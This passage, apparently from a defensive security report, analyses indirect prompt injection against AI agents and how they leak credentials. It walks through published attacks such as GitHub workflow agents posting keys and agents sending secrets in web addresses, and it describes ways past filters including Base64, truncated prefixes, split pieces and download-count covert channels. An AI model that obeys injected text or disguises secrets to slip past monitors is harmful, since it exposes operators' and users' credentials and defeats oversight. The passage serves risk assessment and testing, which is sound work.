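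The largest independent evidence comes from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which a stranger commenting on an issue could not. But an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and met conditions for concealing it, so attacks that worked openly would have counted as failures. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general capability did.

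### Whether a low rate is low enough

Training has produced large improvements quickly, which is the main argument for relying on it. In OpenAI's comparison on the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5% between one flagship model and the next. In Anthropic's, it fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Most of the injections that researchers have found on the open web are much cruder than the attacks in these tests. An operator whose token can only label issues might reasonably accept the small risk that remains.

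Automated attacks have also become harder to build. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains that fixed templates are easy to filter and that searching for a new wording each time takes a lot of computing. Training an attacker model should avoid both problems, but the model learns from its successes, and earlier versions had none against leading models. *Climbing the Hill* names one attacker that reportedly does succeed, GPT-Red, which OpenAI hasn't released.

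However, a test measures resistance to the attacks in it, while a real attacker can adapt to the model. The attacks in OpenAI's comparison came from contests held up to April 2026, and Astra came out in September, so nobody could have adapted them to Astra. In the public contest, attacks that worked on the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A test that uses attacks developed against older models will therefore tend to overstate a newer model's resistance.

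Attackers that learn can have the same problem. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, against Claude models, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that using Shade to compare models requires caution. Another company's model might get a low score partly because Shade had learned attacks that work less well on that model.

Edelman and colleagues' results are the best evidence that this matters for current models. Claude Opus 5 let through 0.2% of single attempts in Gray Swan's test, but it carried out 29.7% of the malicious tasks that Edelman and colleagues planted using misleading wording and imitation formatting. The tasks in the two tests differed, and Edelman and colleagues' attacker had more control over formatting than many real agents would allow. Still, the gap is so wide that it is hard to treat 0.2% as the model's failure rate against every kind of attack.

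Adapting takes skill and some feedback about what worked, so few attackers may bother with an agent that guards little of value. But a strongly motivated attacker can keep trying. Even at Astra's rate of 0.21%, 1,000 attempts like those in OpenAI's test would produce about two successes on average. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% success rate a meaningful risk, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

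I would be wary of applying any published rate to the issue-answering agent, because none of these tests used its tools, sources or confidentiality rule. The operator can get a more relevant estimate by repeating Rahman and Kim's matched test with a canary in place of the repository token and attack pages written by someone who has read the rule. A single leak would show that the rule can fail. A run without leaks would prove less, since by the same kind of confidence interval the operator would need about 3,800 trials with no leak to put the rate below 0.1%, and that bound would cover only the kinds of attack tried.

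## Tracing how a secret can leave

A canary test detects a leak only if someone is monitoring the channel the canary leaves through. Rahman and Kim monitored the agent's message to the user and the addresses it posted data to. Most working agents have other channels too, and an operator needs a list of them before testing or closing any.

The operator found the agent's authors by working backwards from the secret. To find its outbound channels, he works forwards, from the agent to everyone who might receive something from it:

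1. List every tool the agent can use and, for each one, every value the model chooses, such as a web address, a file name, a search term or the text of a message.
2. Add everything the surrounding software does with the agent's output automatically, such as posting the reply, displaying it, logging it or saving it for the next run.
3. For each of these, write down which computers receive the information and who can read what they keep.
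4. If another program or agent picks the information up, continue from there with that program's tools and permissions.
5. Note how much each channel can carry. A comment can hold a whole key, while a button that approves or rejects a change carries one bit at a time.

Most agents will have several of the following channels.

| Channel | What can carry the secret | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
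| Visible reply | The text of the answer | Whoever reads the conversation, or everyone if the software publishes it |
| Web request | The address, and any data sent with it | The site's owner, and the owner of any site it redirects to |
| Image in a reply | The image's address | The owner of the server that holds the image |
| Email or chat message | The text, subject line and attachments | The recipients, whom the model may be able to choose |
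| Public comment | The text | Anyone |
| Code commit | The files, their names and the note that describes the change | Everyone who can read the repository |
| Log | Command output, tool results and error messages | Everyone who can open the log |
| Shared file | The contents or the file name | Everyone who can open the folder, and any program that reads it |
| Call to another agent | The text of the request | That agent, and everyone its own channels reach |

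A secret can leave through an image even if the agent uses no tools, which makes this route easy to miss. Many chat interfaces turn a line of formatted text in the model's reply into an image. The user's browser requests the image from whatever address the model wrote, without the user clicking anything. If that address contains a secret, the request sends the secret to the image's server.

A published page can send data out in the same way, from the browsers of people who have never used the agent. Microsoft found an issue filed on a copy of a large documentation project that steered a bot into adding an invisible image tag to one of the project's pages. The bot then opened a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. If someone had merged and published it, the tag would have run a script in visitors' browsers and sent their session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes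 the attacker was using the copy to try out attacks. The bot could only search files, read them and propose changes, so an operator might well have thought it couldn't send data to an outside server.

### Why a read-only web tool can send data

A tool that fetches web pages can leak a secret through the addresses it requests. Developers often describe such a tool as read-only, which is a fair description of what it can do to a website, but it still has to send the site the address of each page. That address can contain almost any text after the site's name, and the server receives all of it and usually records it in a log. If a steered agent adds the repository token to the end of an address on the attacker's site, the attacker can read the token in the log. The page doesn't have to exist, because the server receives the address before it reports an error.

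The site's name can carry data too. Before connecting to a site, a computer looks up its name in the domain name system, the internet's directory of sites. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers lookups for it, so a secret placed in the first part of the name can reach that owner even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how readily a steered agent would leak a secret through web requests. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, put a fake secret in its context and gave it a tool for making web requests. In every run, the user asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's software fetched a preview of the page and added parts of it to the context, including the title, description and link text. Chat programs fetch similar previews when someone posts a link.

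In one of four parts of the page, the researchers planted an instruction to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of 120 further runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the user got the summary he had asked for, the reply looked harmless, and the data left only through web requests. A safety check on the final reply would have missed nearly all of these attacks, so an operator testing for such leaks has to record the agent's network traffic as well as its replies.

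The 88.1% includes every run in which the agent contacted the attacker's server, whether or not the request contained the secret. This distinction hardly matters when the instruction asked for the whole secret, because the agent made contact in 238 of 240 runs and its first request contained sensitive data in 232. When it asked for pieces, the agent made contact in 185 of 240 runs, but its first request contained a recognisable part of the secret in only 63. Lan and colleagues present the lower figure as evidence that splitting a secret hides it. It could also mean that a small model often got the more complicated instruction wrong. The paper doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived.

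Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple attack texts. But they also made the attack easier by using a small model with almost no system prompt. They suggest that more capable models might do worse because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. They didn't test this, and recent large models had low rates in Gray Swan's tests, which counts against the idea. The 88% leak rate is therefore not a good estimate for current agents. But whichever model an agent runs on, a harmless-looking reply is poor evidence that it didn't leak the secret.

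### Comment and Control

The attacker in Lan and colleagues' work needed his own server to receive the data. In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that an attacker on GitHub doesn't need one. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents that run inside GitHub's automated workflows. Guan found the first attack himself and confirmed the pattern in the other two agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The title plays on "command and control", the security term for the servers through which attackers direct hacked machines.

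| Stage | Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Copilot Agent (GitHub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | An outsider, in the title of a pull request | An outsider, in an issue's title and in comments below it | An outsider, in a hidden part of an issue |
| What started the agent | The new pull request | The new issue and comments | A maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot |
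| Where the keys were | In the process environment, which every command inherited | In the workflow's environment | In the environments of the agent's main program and a tool server |
| What the agent did | Listed the running programs with their environments, and reported the result as a security finding | Wrote the key in its answer | Listed the running programs with their environments, encoded the result and saved it in a file |
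| Where the keys appeared | In a comment on the pull request, and in the workflow's log | In a public comment on the issue | In a file in a new pull request |

In all three cases, the attacker wrote something on GitHub, the agent read it and put the keys on GitHub, and the attacker collected them there. The agents used the same channels they use for legitimate work, since a code reviewer has to post its findings and a coding agent has to submit its changes. An operator who looked only for connections to unfamiliar sites would have seen nothing unusual.

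The Copilot attack is the most instructive because GitHub had added three runtime protections to the agent. The first removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but a shell command could still list the other programs on the machine, and two of those had kept their full environments. The second scanned each change for secrets before the agent submitted it, but it looked for the usual prefixes of GitHub's tokens, which the encoding had altered. The third was a firewall that allowed connections only to approved sites, which had to include GitHub because the agent submits code there. The file that got through was 158 kilobytes long and contained four credentials. The attacker could download it from the pull request even if nobody accepted the request.

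The maintainer in the Copilot attack saw only a harmless request because the attacker's instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display. The other two agents started automatically, so nobody on the project had to do anything. Keys are even less likely to be noticed in the log than in a comment. Guan points out that ordinary users rarely open the log, but an attacker can.

These were demonstrations, and the first used a repository that Guan had set up for the purpose. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to a workflow triggered by a pull request from an outsider's copy of a project. Some projects change that setting, and an attacker can often find out which ones because, as Microsoft notes, a public project's workflow configuration is also public. Before writing an attack, a stranger can also check which tools the agent has and whether its full output goes to the log.

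Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10 on a standard severity scale and paid Guan a $100 reward. It said the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked the command that lists running programs, and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objects that blocking commands one at a time won't work, because other commands can read the same information. Later that month, Microsoft found that Claude Code Action could read its own key from a system file, which supports his objection.

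Google paid $1,337. GitHub closed the report, saying the issue was known and that it couldn't reproduce it. Guan then sent GitHub the filtering code from GitHub's own product, which showed that the company had meant to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report, called the problem an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict, and paid $500.

Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported that none of the three companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier for a flaw in the standard public catalogue. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that people running older versions had no way of knowing about the risk. The lack of an advisory about a product is therefore weak evidence that its channels are safe.

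### Why filters for exact text miss leaks

GitHub's scanner failed for a reason that affects any filter that searches outgoing text for a known secret. Call the secret *s* and the outgoing message *m*. The filter blocks *m* if it contains *s*. An attacker can instead have the agent send

m = f(s),

where *f* is any change that he knows how to reverse. He recovers the secret by reversing *f*, and the filter detects nothing unless *f*(*s*) still happens to contain *s*. The table shows some simple changes to a made-up secret, EXAMPLE-KEY-123.

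| Change | What leaves | Does an exact-text filter catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | EXAMPLE-KEY-123 | Yes |
| Leave out a beginning that all such keys share | KEY-123 | No |
| Encode in Base64, a standard way to rewrite data using 64 characters | RVhBTVBMRS1LRVktMTIz | No |
| Send in four separate requests | EXAM, PLE-, KEY- and 123 | No |

Microsoft demonstrated the shortened version with Anthropic's API keys, which all begin with the same seven characters. GitHub's scanner uses such patterns to recognise keys and black them out. In its attack text, Microsoft presented the task as a compliance review and asked the agent to cut off the first seven characters. The scanner then had no pattern to match, and an attacker could put the missing characters back. Microsoft thinks the cut also made the model less likely to refuse, because the text it was writing no longer looked like a key.

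A more general filter can look for randomness instead of particular text. Lan and colleagues tested one that used *Shannon entropy*, a measure of how varied the characters in a string are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character *i*. Their filter blocked any value in a web address that was longer than 10 characters and had an entropy above 4.0. Real keys, they say, typically score between 4.5 and 5.5.

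Splitting the secret into short pieces is enough to get round this filter too, because short strings can't have high entropy. The maximum for a string of *n* characters is log₂ *n*, reached when all the characters are different. A four-character piece therefore can't score above 2, and no string of 16 characters or fewer can score above 4. Base64 alone wouldn't help the attacker much, since an encoded key usually looks at least as random as the original.

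Lan and colleagues report that no data got past the entropy filter in 30 runs, or past another filter that looked for words such as "secret" and "token" in the address. Those results are hard to interpret because the agent never attempted a leak with the entropy filter on, although it had done so in every run without a filter. A filter that inspects finished requests can't affect whether the model writes one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when it is being monitored, but their description of the filter doesn't mention telling the model about it. Their example 20-character key has an entropy of only about 3.85, so the entropy filter would have let it through. The agent was also asked for the whole secret at once, so the runs didn't test whether either filter would stop a secret sent in pieces.

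A better filter could decode common encodings and piece together requests from the same session, but an attacker could still get past it by altering the secret in a way its designers hadn't thought of. Filters are more useful against accidental leaks, where nobody has disguised the secret. Most of the careless leaks that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills were credentials printed unaltered, which an exact-text search would catch.

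### When each step has approval

In July 2026, Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, described leaks caused by combining steps that each seem safe. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own repositories, with default configurations. He focused on the *harness*, the software around the model that carries out its requests and decides which ones to allow.

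In a typical case, a stranger opens a pull request whose description looks like a bug report and includes some commands. The agent asks to run one, and the harness approves it because the command only reads information. The agent includes the output, which contains a secret, in its answer, and the harness posts the answer publicly, as it does with every answer. The harness doesn't check whether the command's output will stay private or whether the answer contains anything private, so two steps that would be safe separately combine to publish the secret.

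*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes three flaws that Meged found in Anthropic's GitHub agent, each after the company had fixed the one before. Anthropic's software ran 23 checks for malicious commands, but they accepted one Git option as harmless text, and Git then treated it as the location of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell, Meged got secrets out through commands for reading that needed no approval. His last method used public download counts on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data.

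MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) is the official record of that last flaw, CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code's web-fetching tool could visit certain sites without asking for permission, including all of huggingface.co, where anyone can open an account and publish files. A steered agent could therefore request an attacker's files without a permission prompt, even if the operator had restricted its tools. Hugging Face counted each request as a download, so the agent could convey a secret through its choice of files.

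The record doesn't specify an encoding, but a simple one shows why this works. Suppose the attacker publishes one file for each binary digit of the secret, and the agent requests only the files whose digit is 1. The attacker can then work out the secret by checking which files' counts have gone up. No request contains any part of the secret, so even a perfect filter for secret text would find nothing. The agent also never contacts a server that the attacker runs.

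The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. Its severity in MITRE's record is 6.0 out of 10, well below the 9.4 for Guan's attack on the code reviewer. According to MITRE's record, an attacker first had to get text into the agent's context. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the record on 23 June 2026, which lists no known exploitation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which reproduces the advisory's text, credits Novee with reporting the flaw and says that users with automatic updates already had the fix.

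Claude Code had had similar problems before, when its checks for safe commands and trusted websites allowed more than the developers had intended. In August 2025, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, described a list of "safe" commands so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), from February, describes a check that compared only the start of a web address with the trusted names, so an attacker's address could pass if it began with a trusted name.

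Meged found related weaknesses in the other two products. Google's Gemini CLI didn't enforce a restriction set by the operator, and the advisory for this flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, one stage of a workflow could write files that a later stage treated as trustworthy. Meged builds AI agents for security testing at Novee, so he has a commercial interest in such findings, but the published advisories support his main findings. He says Anthropic's fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. In his view, rewarding bugs individually lets a company consider each bug closed while the underlying weakness remains.

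He recommends following everything the agent writes to the next program that uses it, and asking whether that program publishes it, loads it as configuration or passes it to a tool with wider access. This is the fourth step of the procedure for listing channels, and an operator who checks only the agent's own tools will miss it. The Hugging Face flaw shows that, in the third step, an approved website should count as more than one recipient if strangers can publish there, because they may learn something just from seeing that a page had a visitor.

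### The ways out of the issue-answering agent

The issue-answering agent has only three tools that act on the outside world, but following their output gives a longer list of channels.

| Channel | Who could receive a secret | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Anyone who opens the issue, and everyone GitHub emails about it | A whole secret, plain or encoded |
| Web request | The owner of the site, or of any site it redirects to | A whole secret in the address, or a signal in the choice of page |
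| Shell command | The owner of any server that the agent's machine can connect to | Anything the agent's account can read |
| Commit or pull request, if the token has write permission | Everyone who can read the repository | Whole files |
| Workflow log, if the agent runs inside a GitHub workflow | Everyone who can open the log | Whatever the agent's software prints there |
| Saved notes and files | Later runs of the agent, and other programs on the machine | Text that can then leave through any other row |

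The public comment is the most direct way for the repository token to leak, because a steered agent can publish it with one ordinary action. Deleting the comment afterwards doesn't recall the emails GitHub has already sent. The model-provider key can leak the same way once a command has printed it.

The shell makes the list open-ended, because a program that the agent runs to reproduce a bug may contact servers that aren't in the tool descriptions. For this row, the operator has to check which connections the machine's network settings allow, since the list of tools doesn't show them.

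Testing these channels requires the real system, because a simulated comment tool wouldn't show what GitHub's scanner blacks out, what ends up in the log or who gets an email. *GitInject* (2026), an open-source framework for testing agents in GitHub workflows, creates temporary repositories and starts actual workflow runs in them. An operator who replaces each secret with a canary can then check every row of the table. Searching only for the canary's exact text would miss a disguised copy, just as a filter would. A canary that raises an alarm when used can expose such a copy, because a thief has to restore the original value before trying it.

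## Calculating how exposure grows with the number of sources

The issue-answering agent reads 50 new texts a day, and its operator may want to add sources such as chat messages or a second project's issues. Each new source can increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, the number of combinations of secret and source that the operator has to check, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds. These three grow at different rates, so the operator should calculate them separately.

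### More people and more pairs

The people able to attempt an attack are the union of all the sources' authors. If Aᵢ is the set of people who can write to source *i*, directly or through another source, the full set is

A = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ.

A union counts each person once, even if they can write to several sources. The issue-answering agent's list already includes anyone with an account, so a second public project adds hardly anyone. But if an agent reads only the files of a five-person team, adding one public mailbox expands its possible attackers from those five people to anyone who knows the address.

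Each source gives whoever wrote it a possible route to every secret, so an agent with *m* secrets and *n* sources has *mn* secret-source pairs to check. With 6 secrets and 10 sources, that is 60 pairs. If the operator divides the work between two separate agents with 3 secrets and 5 sources each, each agent has 15 pairs and the total falls to 30. Dividing the secrets and sources evenly among *k* separate agents reduces the total to *mn/k*.

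The saving depends on dividing the sources as well as the secrets. Two agents with 3 secrets each that both read all 10 sources still have 60 secret-source pairs between them. The agents also have to be separate, because if one reads the other's messages, the other's sources can indirectly influence it, which restores pairs that the split removed.

The number of pairs measures how much there is to check, not the probability of a leak. An agent with 60 pairs isn't necessarily 60 times as likely to leak as an agent with one, because a single hostile comment that gets an agent to print its environment could reveal every secret there.

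### The chance of at least one leak

Let qᵢ be the chance that text *i* is hostile, and sᵢ the chance that it succeeds if it is. The text then causes a leak with probability qᵢsᵢ and causes none with probability 1 − qᵢsᵢ. If the texts are independent, the chance that none of them causes a leak is the product of these terms. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak:

P = 1 − Π(1 − qᵢsᵢ).

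For the issue-answering agent, assume that q is 1% and s is 10% for every text. Both figures are illustrative. Each text then has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, and the day's 40 comments and 10 web pages give

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%.

In thirty days the agent reads 1,500 texts, which give

1 − 0.999^1500 = 77.7%.

The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of texts while that number is small (50 × 0.1% is 5%). It then levels off, because some of the later attacks succeed against an agent that has already leaked the secret. The count excludes the six tool descriptions because the agent loads the same six on every run. Each one should count once when the operator installs it and again whenever its maker changes it.

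The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. This table shows the thirty-day figure for other values.

| Chance that hostile text succeeds | 0.01% of texts hostile | 0.1% hostile | 1% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 3.77% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 43.2% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 13.9% | 77.7% |

The operator will rarely know which column applies. The rate was about eight pages per million in Khodayari and colleagues' search of the web, which is well below the first column, but about 1% in the study of real CVs. It may also jump when someone takes an interest in a project.

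Published values of s are easier to find but depend on the test. The top row uses the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, and the middle row uses GPT-5.6 Sol's average in OpenAI's own indirect tests. According to TechRepublic, Sol did worst of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's tests, with Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%. The order is reversed in the Gray Swan comparison that Anthropic published, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. An operator choosing between these models could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which published rates they put into the formula.

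### When successes come in clusters

The formula treats each hostile text as a fresh chance, but the same model reads them all. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the agent always yields to the attack in question and a 90% chance that it never does. The average success rate is still 10%. After thirty days the agent has almost certainly read a hostile text, so the chance of a leak is

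0.10 × (1 − 0.99^1500) ≈ 10%,

compared with 77.7% under independence. The first day's figures are much closer, at about 4% and 4.9%, so a short trial would hardly distinguish the two cases.

For a given average success rate, this kind of clustering always lowers the chance of at least one leak, because 1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ rises more and more slowly as s increases. The formula that assumes independence therefore gives an upper limit if the main uncertainty is whether the agent is vulnerable at all. But if an operator's agent is in the vulnerable 10%, every hostile text will work on it. Changing the model or system prompt could also change whether the agent is vulnerable. If the operator changed the model monthly and each new model had an independent 10% chance of making the agent vulnerable, the chance of having a vulnerable agent at some point in the year would be about 72%.

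In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, successful attempts were strongly clustered in certain scenarios. The company ran many attempts in each scenario and reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. If every attempt in a test had the same independent chance of success, the successes would have been spread over many more scenarios. The figures here are for the model with extended thinking and without additional safeguards, and the last column is calculated from the others.

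| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios expected if chances were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

In the graphical-interface test, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded in one scenario, and none of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios did.

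Human attackers' results are uneven too. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge in which teams tried to get malicious emails past an AI assistant's defences. It reports how many attempts the successful teams made before their first success. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the standard deviation of this count would roughly equal the average. Against a text classifier, the average was 89 attempts, but the reported spread was 426. Against a defence that used a language model as a judge, the figures were 506 and 948. Differences in the teams' skill and the levels' difficulty must account for some of this, but skill and difficulty also vary in real attacks.

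However, treating attempts as independent is sometimes a good approximation. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured repeated attempts on open-weight models and found a dispersion ratio of 1.24, where 1 means that results vary no more than they would if attempts were independent. The models obeyed at least once in 86.1% of cases within three attempts and in 99.6% within ten. When the attacker only repeated the same prompt, the ten-attempt figure fell to 93.6%. These models obeyed about half of all single attempts in the most successful family of attacks, which left less room for the sharp division Anthropic found between one weak scenario and many strong ones.

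The formula can also underestimate exposure, because it has one term per text and so omits attacks that need several texts to work together. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) calls an attack "multi-payload" if it needs complementary instructions or data from several texts. *Divide and Inject* (2026) reports average success rates of 40.7% and 47.6% for attacks divided between separate tool outputs. A check that examines each text separately could pass every part of such an attack.

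### Attackers who choose where to write

An average success rate describes an attacker who picks a source at random. A targeted attacker writes to the weakest source he can reach, so the highest success rate among those sources matters more. If he certainly writes there, q no longer reduces the risk, and *k* independent attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − s_max)ᵏ.

Suppose attacks through issue comments succeed 10% of the time, and the operator adds nine sources through which attacks never succeed. The average success rate across sources falls from 10% to 1%, but an attacker who targets issue comments still has a 10% chance with each comment he posts.

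At the average success rate of 0.54% in Anthropic's graphical-interface test, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. In the one scenario where attacks succeeded, the rate was 7.5% per attempt, which would raise that chance to 79%. The attacker would first have to find that scenario, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting and that they risk detection if they keep trying.

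Attackers can also improve their text between attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. The researchers then revised each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five.

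The formula for independent attempts underestimates the measured rate for GPT-5.5 and overestimates it for Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5's starting rate of 0.49% would give 27% after 64 independent attempts, but the measured rate was more than twice that because the attacker's text improved. Sonnet 5's starting rate of 2.05% would give 73%, but the measured rate was less than half that, presumably because for many tasks every revision failed. The original injections worked more often on Sonnet 5 than on GPT-5.5, and this order reversed after the revisions.

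Theft through an agent's actions may be harder than these totals suggest. Attacks that required the agent to change something in an application succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. Attacks that only had to affect the answer succeeded 40.57% and 81.43% of the time, respectively. But the issue-answering agent publishes its answers, so an attack that only affects the answer could still reveal the repository token.

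Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, although the researchers had developed the attacks on each agent separately. That is about nine-tenths of the tasks on which Sonnet 5 failed. If an operator gives the same work to two models and requires them to agree, multiplying their failure rates will therefore tend to underestimate how often both fail.

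### What a test without leaks leaves open

If the true success rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no leaks in 200 independent trials is (1 − r)^200. Setting this equal to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

At any higher rate, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. (The limit of 1.9% for gpt-4o's 200 trials without a leak came from a slightly more cautious kind of interval.) At 1.5%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent hostile texts succeeds is

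1 − 0.985^100 = 78%.

So a test of 200 trials with no leaks can't rule out a 78% chance of a leak over 100 hostile texts. That is the top of the range, not the most likely value, and the true chance could be zero. If 1% of the texts the issue-answering agent reads were hostile, the agent would take about 200 days to read 100 hostile ones.

Operators can use the same calculation to decide how many trials to run. After *N* clean trials, the chance of a leak over *M* hostile texts could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(M/N). If the agent then reads as many hostile texts as there were trials, this upper limit is 95%. To lower the limit to 5% over 100 hostile texts, the operator would need about 5,800 clean trials.

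A test in which no attack succeeds is weaker evidence when many of its trials repeat the same attack, because the repeats add little new information. Rahman and Kim's 200 trials on gpt-4o covered only ten classes of attack. If the model's response depended mainly on the class, the test was closer to ten independent trials than to 200. By the same calculation, up to about 26% of comparable classes could then work.

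The same problem arises with Anthropic's test of Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios with the company's strongest safeguards on. The attacker had ten attempts in each scenario, and counting all 1,290 gives an upper limit of about 0.23% on the success rate. Counting each scenario once gives 2.3%. This figure is safer because the successes without those safeguards were concentrated in a few scenarios. Neither limit carries over to other kinds of attack or to other tools, as the gap between coding and graphical interfaces in VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests.

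### One hostile tool server among five

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) gives the clearest reported evidence that attack success rises with the number of sources. It studies the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting tools to agents. The user runs a host application, such as Claude Desktop, containing a client that connects to one or more servers, which are separate programs that provide data or functions. The model uses the servers' descriptions to choose which function to call, and the results from every server enter the same context. The paper notes that the protocol doesn't define boundaries between the servers. A response from one can therefore influence what the agent asks another to do.

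Maloyan and Namiot used 847 attack scenarios, of which they adapted 312 from a test called InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, and wrote the other 137 themselves. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Four servers handled files, code repositories, databases and workplace messages, and a fifth was custom-built to test unusual uses of the protocol. In one experiment, they varied the number of connected servers while an attacker controlled exactly one.

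| Servers connected | Attack success rate | Rate at which the attack spread to other servers' operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | – |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The formula doesn't predict this rise, because a server that is certainly harmless adds a term with q = 0, which leaves P unchanged. If the measurement is right, the success rate of the hostile server's text must depend on what else the agent can use.

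Maloyan and Namiot attribute the rise to a larger attack surface across servers. Their figures fit a simple version of this explanation, in which each added harmless server gives the attacker another independent 20% chance of success. The failure rate falls by about a fifth with each added server, from 52.2% to 41.6%, 32.9% and 21.7%. But many curves can fit four points, and the paper doesn't report how many trials each row represents, how the three models contributed, or what counted as success.

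The rise may have other causes. Attacks that spread between servers need at least two, so the mix of attacks may have changed between rows. That probably can't explain the whole rise, because the most successful type of attack in the study averaged 67.2%, below the five-server figure. Longer tool lists may also have made the models more susceptible to attack. A better experiment would keep the attacker's goal fixed and add servers that are useless for it. If the success rate stayed level, the original rise must have come from the extra targets.

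The 47.8% in the first row matches the study's overall rate for injections in retrieved data, so Maloyan and Namiot may have taken it from that experiment rather than measuring it under the same conditions as the other rows. According to the abstract, the protocol increases attack success by 23–41%, but one difference in the results is only 16.6 percentage points.

Two other results make the extra-targets explanation more plausible. In the same study, attacks that spread between servers succeeded 61.3% of the time when data could flow freely between them and 8.7% when the software blocked all of it. In a small pilot with a Qwen agent, reported in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with ordinary tool calls and in none of 108 when the agent saw only about 2.4 tools at a time. The paper attributes the zero mainly to the attacker's target tools being unavailable.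 If this explanation is right, a harmless server increases exposure by adding secrets and abilities, even if nobody can write to it.

Limiting an agent to a few tools protects it only if the selection is trustworthy. In the same pilot, a language model chose the tools for each task from a catalogue that included one poisoned tool. It selected that tool in all 39 tasks when the tool's description said to always select it, and in none when the description used either of two softer wordings.

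Maloyan and Namiot fixed the number of hostile servers at one, but connecting more servers also makes it more likely that at least one is hostile. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) asked 20 people to choose servers. They chose 3.15 on average, and 15 of them (75%) picked at least one malicious server. The researchers had supplied the malicious servers, so 75% isn't an estimate for real marketplaces. Still, the result means the operator can't assume that the servers the formula treats as harmless have q = 0.

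### Texts the agent never reaches

Attack success rates don't always rise with the number of things an agent could read. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed a hostile text in one of the first five tool results and ran 20 scenarios for each position. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 12 scenarios when the text came first, four when it came second, two when it came third, and none when it came fourth or fifth.

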